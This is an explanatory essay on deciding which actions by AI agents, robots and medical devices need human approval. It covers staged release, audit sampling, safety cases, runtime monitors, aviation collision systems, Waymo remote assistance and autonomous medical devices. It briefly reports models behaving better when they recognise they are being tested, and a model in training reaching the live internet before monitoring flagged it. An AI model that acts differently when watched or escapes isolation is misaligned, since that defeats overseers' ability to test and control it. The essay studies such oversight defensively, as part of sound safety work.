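An agent's average failure rate on friendly messages is a poor guide to how it will handle an attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs. If one sentence in a thousand would trick an agent into leaking a file, ordinary correspondents may almost never write it, but an attacker who discovers it will send it every time. To measure this risk, the organisation needs people who try to deceive the agent, and it should report their success rate separately.

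A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models notice that they are being tested and set levels at which this blocks further progress. A company that only uses an agent can compare its test results with a random sample of its real work. If the agent does much better in tests, the company should judge it by the real work.

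Hsu and colleagues propose that every claim about an agent's reliability should have an expiry date and should end early if certain things change. These changes include a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model that could alter the behaviour tested. They also suggest a stricter version in which the claim lapses after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with new information, which would catch changes that nobody thought to report.

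### Capability and reliability

A common argument for removing an approval is that a new model can do harder work. The best-known measure of that ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time.

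A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. By May 2026, it put the 50% horizon of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say how much longer the newer model's horizon is.

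Even 80% reliability is far below what an unattended agent needs. If the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's results kept its shape, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take an expert about seven seconds. That estimate is too far from the data to trust, but it shows that a long 50% horizon is weak evidence about rare failures.

The horizon also measures whether an agent finishes tasks, without accounting for harm. An agent that completes a difficult job but deletes the backups counts as a success, and one that safely gives up and reports this counts as a failure. A longer horizon is a reason to test an agent on harder work, but it doesn't replace a record of the harm the agent has caused.

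### Five stages of release

An organisation can collect that record while people still limit the damage an agent can do, by starting the agent with no power to act and granting it in stages. Each stage needs certain controls in place before it begins and specific evidence before it ends.

| Stage | Needed before it begins | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | An accountable owner, a precise category of action, and no power to act | Close agreement with staff who decided the same cases without seeing the agent's advice, and no recommendation that would have done serious harm |
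| Approval of each action | Software that holds every action, and reviewers who catch planted errors | A clean record long enough for the tolerated rate of harm, corrected for what reviewers miss |
| Action after a delay for veto | Someone on duty, a working cancel control, and a delay longer than that person needs | Few vetoes, and a thorough check of completed actions that finds no excess harm |
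| Action with sampled audit | Harm that is small or reversible, complete logs, and random selection | Enough clean audits to support the tolerated rate, and successful tests of the limits and safe state |
| Action within operating limits | Limits that the agent can't change, a tested safe state, and automatic alarms | No further stage. A smaller audit continues, and permission expires unless the owner renews it |

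In the third stage, an action goes ahead after a delay unless a person cancels it, so an error goes through if nobody is watching. Planted errors should therefore continue, to test whether the person on duty still catches them. The delay can protect against irreversible harm because the person can cancel before the action happens, whereas a sampled audit finds the loss only afterwards. An action that could do serious and irreversible harm should therefore skip the fourth stage and stay under approval or a veto unless operating limits can cap the damage.

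Hsu and colleagues add two requirements for agents in banks. An agent that fails a critical safety test can't pass, even if its average performance is good. There must also be evidence that an agent working without approval can halt a dangerous action, limit the damage, preserve important data and undo changes.

Evidence can also be graded by whether the agent was tested and who tested it. At the lowest level, the institution compiles its own documents and settings without testing the agent. At the next level, the institution runs tests itself, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. Even the lowest level can reveal a problem, such as a policy that allows an agent only to read files when its password also lets it change them. But it can't show how the agent behaves, so it isn't enough to remove an approval from anything serious.

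OpenAI applies a similar sequence to whole models. In its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each step. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, then more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system as access widens.

### What brings approval back

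The owner should decide before the first unattended action which events will restore approval. After an incident, those who benefit from the agent's speed will have reasons to call it an exception. The list should include at least these:

- a seriously harmful action, or a near miss of a kind that the organisation had ruled out;
- a new model, tool, permission, setting or owner;
- the failure of a control, such as a gap in the logs or a spending cap that didn't work;
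- an audit that finds more harm than the tolerated rate;
- a serious alert that nobody resolves in time;
- the expiry of the evidence.

An unresolved alert should stop the agent automatically, since harm could continue while people wait for proof of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

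A fast response matters because an agent keeps acting while people investigate. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 125 in those 18 minutes. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes a central control that can stop further output from the company's research models within 35 seconds of an order.

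Restoring approval can be harder than removing it. At two minutes a request, approving 10,000 actions a day takes 333 hours, the work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A company that has reassigned its reviewers can't bring them back immediately. It would have to stop the agent or slow it to the number of actions the remaining staff can review each day, so the plan should include that number.

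The agent should then regain its freedom in stages, based on new evidence that addresses the failure. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. It paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, gave users more control, and then restored limited access.

### How many actions to audit

Auditing a sample costs much less than approving everything, but a small sample can easily miss a few harmful actions. Suppose an auditor checks a random share s of all actions, and k of them are harmful. The chance that one particular harmful action escapes inspection is 1 − s, so the chance of inspecting at least one is

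1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If ten of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are harmful and the auditor checks 5% of all actions, the chance of inspecting at least one harmful action that day is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After six days, with 60 harmful actions, the chance is about 95%.

| Share audited | Actions checked a day | Chance of inspecting at least one of 10 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
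| 5% | 500 | 40% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% |
| 26% | 2,600 | 95% |

An auditor may inspect a harmful action and not recognise it as harmful. If auditors recognise half the harmful actions they see, a 5% audit finds only as many as a 2.5% audit that misses none, and the chance of finding a problem on the first day falls from 40% to 22%.

For a single catastrophic action, k is 1 and the chance of inspecting it is s, so a 5% audit would miss it 95% of the time. Audits are therefore best at finding small harms that recur. They also keep the agent's record up to date. Six days of 500 clean checks a day add up to 3,000, enough to support a rate below one in 1,000 if the auditors are reliable.

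An organisation is more likely to find problems if it checks a larger share of risky actions, such as payments to new suppliers. It should still check some of the rest at random, because a list of risky actions includes only the ones somebody thought of. The agent shouldn't be able to predict which actions will be checked, and the software should choose them only after the agent has taken them.

### The safety case

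These kinds of evidence aren't enough by themselves to justify a decision. A long clean record may come from an old model, and a proven spending cap doesn't protect confidential files. Engineers in dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It makes a claim, explains why the evidence supports it, and states its assumptions so that others can challenge them. Because the claim is tied to a context, a safety case for one use doesn't cover another.

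In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.) OpenAI said it aspired to make this documentation a safety case, but acknowledged that AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

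The proposal also sets out a procedure, which 卜 summarises in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case must cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. Another team member then writes a dissent report to look for flaws in the argument and independently estimate the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate its plan for pausing every affected run.

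The dissent report and the pause are the most useful parts for other organisations. The report makes disagreeing somebody's job, and the pause allows for the possibility that the case stops being true. The vetoes are less independent, because their holders work for the company that wants the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

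A case relevant to the pause rule soon arose. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Such a discovery should prompt the company to re-examine its argument. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

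The group leader could write a much shorter case for letting her agent pay known suppliers without her approval. The agent pays about ten bills a month, each for $40, so 3,000 error-free payments would take 25 years, and she can't rely on its record. She would instead claim that she can't lose more than $400 in a month. As evidence, she can show that her bank enforces the cap and the list of recipients, and that it refused a test payment above the limit. She then asks a colleague to look for a flaw. He notices that the agent has her password for the bank's website, where anyone who logs in can raise the cap. She has to take that access away before she removes the approval.

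## Drawing the line in robotics

The group leader's agent can wait until she gets back from lunch to pay a bill, but a robot may have less than a second to avoid hurting someone. So the first thing to establish about any robot action is whether a person could respond in time.

### When there is no time to ask

In 2000, the psychologist Marc Green reviewed studies of braking and concluded that drivers start to brake in about 0.7 seconds when they expect to and about 1.5 seconds when they are surprised. People who have let a machine drive can need much longer, because they first have to work out what is happening. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take back control with no emergency, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A UN regulation on cars that drive themselves on motorways normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before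 the car starts to stop on its own.

Grasping allows even less time. If a glass slips out of a robot's gripper, it falls about 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second, which is roughly how long a person takes to react to something they see, so the robot's software has to tighten the grip. A person can still decide beforehand how hard the robot may squeeze, so that it doesn't crush the glass or someone's hand.

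A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what these delays mean on a road. In January 2026, a driverless car owned by Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The car was travelling at 17 mph when she ran out between two vehicles in a queue, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The car braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries.

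A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. A speed of 17 mph is 7.6 metres per second. Suppose the software starts braking after 0.3 seconds, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 2.3 metres before braking and 4.1 metres while braking, or 6.4 metres in total. If a surprised driver took 1.5 seconds to brake, the car would need 15.5 metres to stop.

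If the girl came into view 6 metres ahead, the automatic system would hit her at about 5 mph. The surprised driver would hit her at the full 17 mph, because the car would cover 11.4 metres before he braked. Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The NTSB's report gives neither the impact speed nor the distance, so the 6 metres is an assumption. A careful human driver might have expected children there and slowed down.

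Approval from a remote operator would have been useless, since the car would have covered more than 2 metres while the signals travelled to the operator and back. But a person could have helped by setting a lower speed in advance. At 15 mph, the car in this example stops in 5.2 metres and doesn't reach the girl. The real car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier. People have plenty of time to set operating limits, such as how fast a car may pass a queue of vehicles outside a school, so they should approve those limits when they are too slow to approve individual actions.

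### Runtime assurance

Setting a speed limit doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep to it. Modern robots often rely on neural networks, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems of this kind as still out of reach. Runtime assurance avoids the need for it by checking the machine's commands as it works. The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, has four parts in the description given by *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021): a main controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the two controllers. In a delivery robot, they would work like this:

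1. The main controller proposes a command, such as "speed up to 10 mph".
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be a moment later if it obeyed, and checks whether the backup could still keep it within its limits from there.
3. If the backup could, the switch lets the command through. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.
4. The backup carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as braking in a straight line, and brings the robot to a safe state. The main controller regains control only when the robot is well clear of the danger, or when a person restarts it.

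The monitor has to act before the robot reaches a limit, because at the limit it may be too late to stop. *Certified Control* (2021) therefore distinguishes the safe region, which contains every acceptable state, from a smaller recovery region, where the backup can always keep the machine safe. In the earlier example, the car leaves the safe region if it hits a parked van. At 17 mph, the recovery region ends 6.4 metres from the van, so the monitor must start braking before the car gets any closer than that.

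Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch, which can be much simpler than the main controller. The proof doesn't assume that the neural network behaves well, so it still holds when engineers install a new version of the network. The old version's clean record would be weaker evidence that the new one is safe.

F-16 fighter jets use the same idea against human error, with the pilot as the unverified main controller. When the jet's ground collision avoidance system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over with a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. The system has saved pilots who lost consciousness in a turn and couldn't have approved the manoeuvre.

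A fixed manoeuvre doesn't suit every machine. An aircraft flying in a group, for example, may hit another if it pulls up. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let the backup be a complicated program that nobody has verified either. Before the machine acts, the software must hold a complete escape plan that has passed a safety check. If the next plan fails the check, the machine carries out the last one that passed. They proved that this keeps the machine safe, and showed that it prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

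These proofs assume that the monitor has accurate positions for the objects around the robot. If a camera doesn't detect the child, the monitor will calculate the stopping distance to the van behind her, and the robot could hit her. Even perfect sensors can't detect a child hidden by a parked car, so people may have to set a lower speed where someone could step out. A monitor can also be too cautious. If it brakes for every plastic bag, the car behind may hit the robot, and the owner will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

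The designer also has to find a state that is safe. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance.

### Two aircraft, one instruction each

For decades, airliners have used a system called TCAS to decide automatically how to avoid collisions. It repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If a collision looks possible, TCAS warns the pilots. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point.

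The two aircraft must not both climb or both descend. When one system selects a climb, it sends the other a message not to climb, so the other selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. Each address is unique, so only one aircraft reverses. Pilots then have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly it.

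The decision is distributed because no central computer or controller takes part. But the rules come from one published standard that every system follows, not from the aircraft, and regulators certify the equipment.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled part of his collision warning system and cut off the main telephone line, so controllers elsewhere who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

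The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's pilots obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had already started descending, and the controller repeated his order, so they continued. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

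German investigators found that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's order might also have worked if TCAS hadn't existed, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would probably have passed below a 757 that stayed level. But the pilots received instructions from both TCAS and the controller, who didn't know what TCAS had told them.

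The rules were partly to blame, because international guidance and the airline's manuals didn't clearly state which instruction had priority. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided in similar circumstances. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over.

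Engineers also found a weakness in TCAS that affected every aircraft using it, because they all ran the same logic. TCAS could reverse its instructions if one aircraft didn't follow them, but the version in use didn't do so reliably when both aircraft were descending together. A later version corrected this.

The new rule bars humans from intervening in the last half minute, because a late instruction can make a plan that two machines have already agreed on fail. The same problem could arise with warehouse robots or driverless cars. If two robots agree that one will pass on the left, an operator who steers only one of them may cause the collision he is trying to prevent. A safer control would stop both robots.

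### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why automatic systems should not always have priority. Its flight software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was not climbing too steeply, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

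Boeing had counted on the pilots as the backup, and its safety analysis assumed they would recognise the fault and react within about four seconds. But the aircraft's manuals didn't tell pilots that MCAS existed, and the same faulty sensor set off other alarms they had to deal with. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

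TCAS and MCAS differ in what happens when they are wrong. A mistaken TCAS instruction usually takes the plane a few hundred feet off its altitude, and pilots know about the system and train for it. The original MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down until the pilots no longer had the strength to pull it up. The redesigned version compares readings from both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each event, and the pilots can always overpower it.

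An automatic action therefore needs limits, even when it is meant for safety. A designer who relies on a person to correct it should measure how long ordinary users take to do so while several alarms are sounding, and include that time in the safety analysis.

### What remote staff decide

When the software in a Waymo driverless taxi is uncertain, the car sends a question, and the next available person answers it. These people don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of them on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

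Letters from the companies, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), explain what these staff can do. At Waymo, they answer questions about what the cameras show and suggest routes around obstacles, and the car can reject a suggestion. Waymo says that the car's requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and that the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph, a cap that keeps the stopping distance short enough for someone driving over a network.

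Seven companies answered Markey's questions, but his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that none would disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of a good safety record is due to the software. The average delay between car and operator ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. No standard specifies how much delay is acceptable when an operator gives the car advice.

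Remote advice can make a car less safe. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus picking up children. It asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The car was able to reject bad advice but didn't reject this answer. Waymo had announced a software recall over school buses a month earlier.

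A designer could treat the human agent's two answers differently. If the agent says that there is a school bus, the car should stay put at once, because an unnecessary wait does little harm. If the agent says that there isn't, the car should move only if its own cameras no longer detect flashing lights or a stop arm. When the agent and the software disagree, the car should take the more cautious option or, if it is blocking traffic, ask a second person.

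### The safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer cautions that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, so some of those miles were driven by systems it no longer uses.

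As the RAND calculation showed, a record of this length also provides little evidence about deaths alone. Waymo's safety hub compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so its figures don't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

Waymo's freeway record was worse. By June 2026, its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles, Motor1 reports. Waymo had paused freeway trips in May and gradually resumed them from late July after changing the software, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, according to Sataua.

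The company then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Waymo has no permanent fix yet, so it keeps the cars off freeways. A separate recall the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had corrected that fault before it filed the recall.

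A crash rate couldn't have revealed the freeway problem, because there were no crashes. The regulator acted on near misses in one type of driving and left the rest of the service running. The same kind of failure had recurred within about three months of the July repair, so restoring a permission requires new evidence.

### Eight hundred cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes request confirmation from a remote human agent that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose sharply and the answers slowed, so some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

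Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion as well as stops at dark traffic lights.

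The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate vehicle. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, it says, and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of which had caused the blackout.

The cars handled most junctions correctly. In a post quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car's decision to wait was reasonable on its own, but the blackout left hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time, and they all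 relied on the same pool of people. Average demand was therefore a poor guide to the number of staff needed, as it is in an office where many agents report the same broken service.

Stanford CIS also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

Hiring more human agents would help less than sending them fewer questions. Waymo says it can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives its cars the context they lack and reduces their requests. One person's decision about a region can then replace hundreds of decisions about individual junctions. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, so it can react sooner than it did in December. A fleet should also have a rule for unanswered questions.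 A car that gets no reply within, say, 30 seconds could leave the junction when its sensors show a clear path and wait at the kerb.

### Factories, fleets and humanoids

Industrial robots have worked under similar principles for years. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for them, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. The 2025 revision added detailed requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. Its requirements apply to the whole application because the same arm may be safe moving foam blocks but dangerous holding a knife.

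Under the standard, a robot can operate without a person approving each movement. Accepted safeguards include slowing or stopping the robot as someone approaches and limiting its force so that contact doesn't cause injury. With either safeguard, people choose the limits and test them before work starts, and the control system enforces them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, extends this approach to machines that learn or move around on their own. Such a machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. An autonomous mobile machine that needs a supervisor must not run unless the supervisory function is active.

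The regulation also limits the supervisor's remote control to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position, and the system must not let him do anything that could add new risks. This is much like the restraint that air traffic controllers learned after Überlingen. These limits suit a fleet, because one person watching fifty robots can't know enough about any one of them to steer it well.

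Robot fleets need human approval for changes that can wait for review, such as software updates. An update can put the same fault into every robot overnight, so someone should approve it for a few robots first and extend it to the others after a trial. Someone should approve access to new areas in the same way. In swarm experiments, robots could vote to expel a faulty member, but a warehouse with one owner can simply let an operator remove it.

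A humanoid robot that balances on two legs falls over if someone cuts its power, which breaks the assumption in many safety systems that a machine is safe once its power is off. An emergency stop could drop a heavy machine onto the person who pressed the button. The robot needs a safe state it can reach under power, such as kneeling with its load on the ground, and enough reserve power to get there. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

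Humanoids in homes also raise questions of consent. The robotics company 1X, which began taking orders for a household humanoid in 2025, planned to have its staff remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Those staff can see into the home through the robot's cameras. The people who live there should decide when staff guide the robot, even if remote guidance never causes an accident.

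### Weapons

The case for human judgement over weapons is moral as well as technical. In a 2013 report to the UN, the lawyer Christof Heyns argued that a machine can't understand the value of a life and shouldn't decide to kill people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't act out of fear or anger. If tests showed he was right, that would remove the technical objection but not Heyns's, which doesn't depend on how often the machine is right.

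Current policies don't always require a person to approve each attack. The US Department of Defense requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include judgments people make before they switch the weapon on. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to strictly limit the rest.

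A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so its crew sets the conditions for firing in advance and keeps the power to stop the system. The moral objection is weaker when the target is a missile, but a system can mistake an aircraft for one. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person made the decision, but with too little time and information to correct the system's mistake. If the moral argument is right, a human operator must be able to find out what the target is and refuse to fire.

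### Which robot actions need a person

The table sorts common robot actions into those the robot can take automatically, those a human must supervise and those a human must approve. An action belongs in the first group only if its operating limits have been tested, and in the second only if the robot can reach a safe state when the supervisor doesn't respond.

| Robot action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
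| Brake for a person in the way | Automatic | The deadline is under a second, and an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one |
| Tighten the grip on a slipping object | Automatic, up to a fixed force | A person reacts too late, but can set the force in advance |
| Climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | Automatic decision, which pilots or the autopilot carry out | The two aircraft have already coordinated, so a late human instruction can cause a collision |
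| Carry goods along a mapped warehouse route | Supervision | Single trips do little harm, but someone must notice a fault that affects the whole fleet |
| Drive through a junction with dark traffic lights | Supervision of the whole area | Waiting for an answer at every junction can block emergency vehicles |
| Pass a stopped school bus with its stop arms out | Automatically forbidden | A child may be crossing, and a remote agent can be wrong |
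| Steer a stranded car from a remote centre | Approval, at walking pace | The car is already stopped, and low speed keeps the stopping distance short |
| Restart after a collision or a safety stop | Approval | There is usually time to check, and the cause may still be present |
| Install new software or open a new type of road | Approval, then a trial on a few vehicles | One mistake could affect every vehicle, and nobody needs the change within minutes |
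| Let remote staff see through a household robot's cameras | Approval by the people who live there | It is their privacy, even if no accident is likely |
| Fire at an incoming missile | Supervision, within conditions the crew has set | There may be only seconds to act, but the system can mistake an aircraft for a missile |
| Attack a person | Approval by someone able to judge the target and refuse | The harm is irreversible, and the moral objection remains even if the machine is accurate |

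## Drawing the line in medicine

Some medical devices treat patients without waiting for approval because a person would respond too late. Surgeons implanted the first automatic defibrillator in a patient in 1980. The device uses a shock to stop ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps blood. The patient loses consciousness within seconds, and each minute without a shock lowers the chance of survival by roughly a tenth.

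### Devices that have never asked

An implanted defibrillator senses each heartbeat through a wire in the heart, and its software measures the time between beats. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for longer than a set time, the device tries to end the fast rhythm with rapid pacing or a shock. It then checks whether normal beats have returned and treats the heart again if they haven't. A doctor chooses the rate and the time, which are the device's operating limits.

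In 2002, Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-II, a trial of 1,232 patients whose hearts had been badly damaged by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 19.8% of the patients without a defibrillator died, compared with 14.2% of those who received one. The defibrillators prevented about one death for every 18 implanted.

Moss's group later tested the limits in MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients. In the first group, the device had the usual settings and treated any rhythm above 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds or less. In the second, it treated only rhythms of 200 or more, and in the third it waited much longer before it acted. Within about 17 months, 20% of the patients with the usual settings had received treatment they didn't need, compared with 4% and 5% in the other groups. Death rates were 6.6% with the usual settings and 3.2% with the higher rate. The third group's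 rate was 4.9%, but its difference from the first group's could be due to chance. Doctors didn't approve individual shocks in any group, but the settings they chose had a large effect on how well the patients did.

Automated insulin delivery works more slowly. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, and too much can kill them. In the Control-IQ system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and software predicts the level half an hour ahead. The pump gives more insulin if the software predicts a high level and stops if it predicts a dangerously low one. It can also give an extra dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the standard calculated amount, because nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body. The patient and doctor set the basic rates, and the patient still enters meals. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump returns to its preset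 rate.

Sue Brown and colleagues tested the system in 2019 with 168 people aged 14 and over. After six months, those using it spent 71% of the day in the healthy glucose range, up from 61%. The control group, who had the same kind of sensor and a pump without the automation, stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 2.6 hours a day. One user developed a dangerous shortage of insulin when the tube from the pump failed. The software couldn't correct this because it could only act through the pump.

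### Diagnosis without a doctor

These devices soon measure the results of their actions. But when a program misses a disease on a scan, nobody may find out for years, so its maker has to establish its accuracy before it is used.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first program that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the program gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or test again in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no diagnosis.

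In the pivotal trial, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, without seeing the program's results. The program detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Both figures exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance with the FDA.

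Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 100 have the disease. The program would refer 87 of those 100, along with about 84 healthy patients. It would miss the other 13, who would be told to come back in a year. These errors are tolerable because a specialist examines everyone the program refers, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for the next year's test to catch most of the 13. The FDA limited the program to adults not already diagnosed with retinopathy. Patients who already have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters need to see a specialist, whatever the program finds. The program doesn't check for other eye diseases, so a negative result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

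Removing the doctor from the test can also get more people tested, which matters even if a specialist is more accurate, because some patients never see one. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate test by the program or the usual referral to an eye doctor. All those offered the program completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred.

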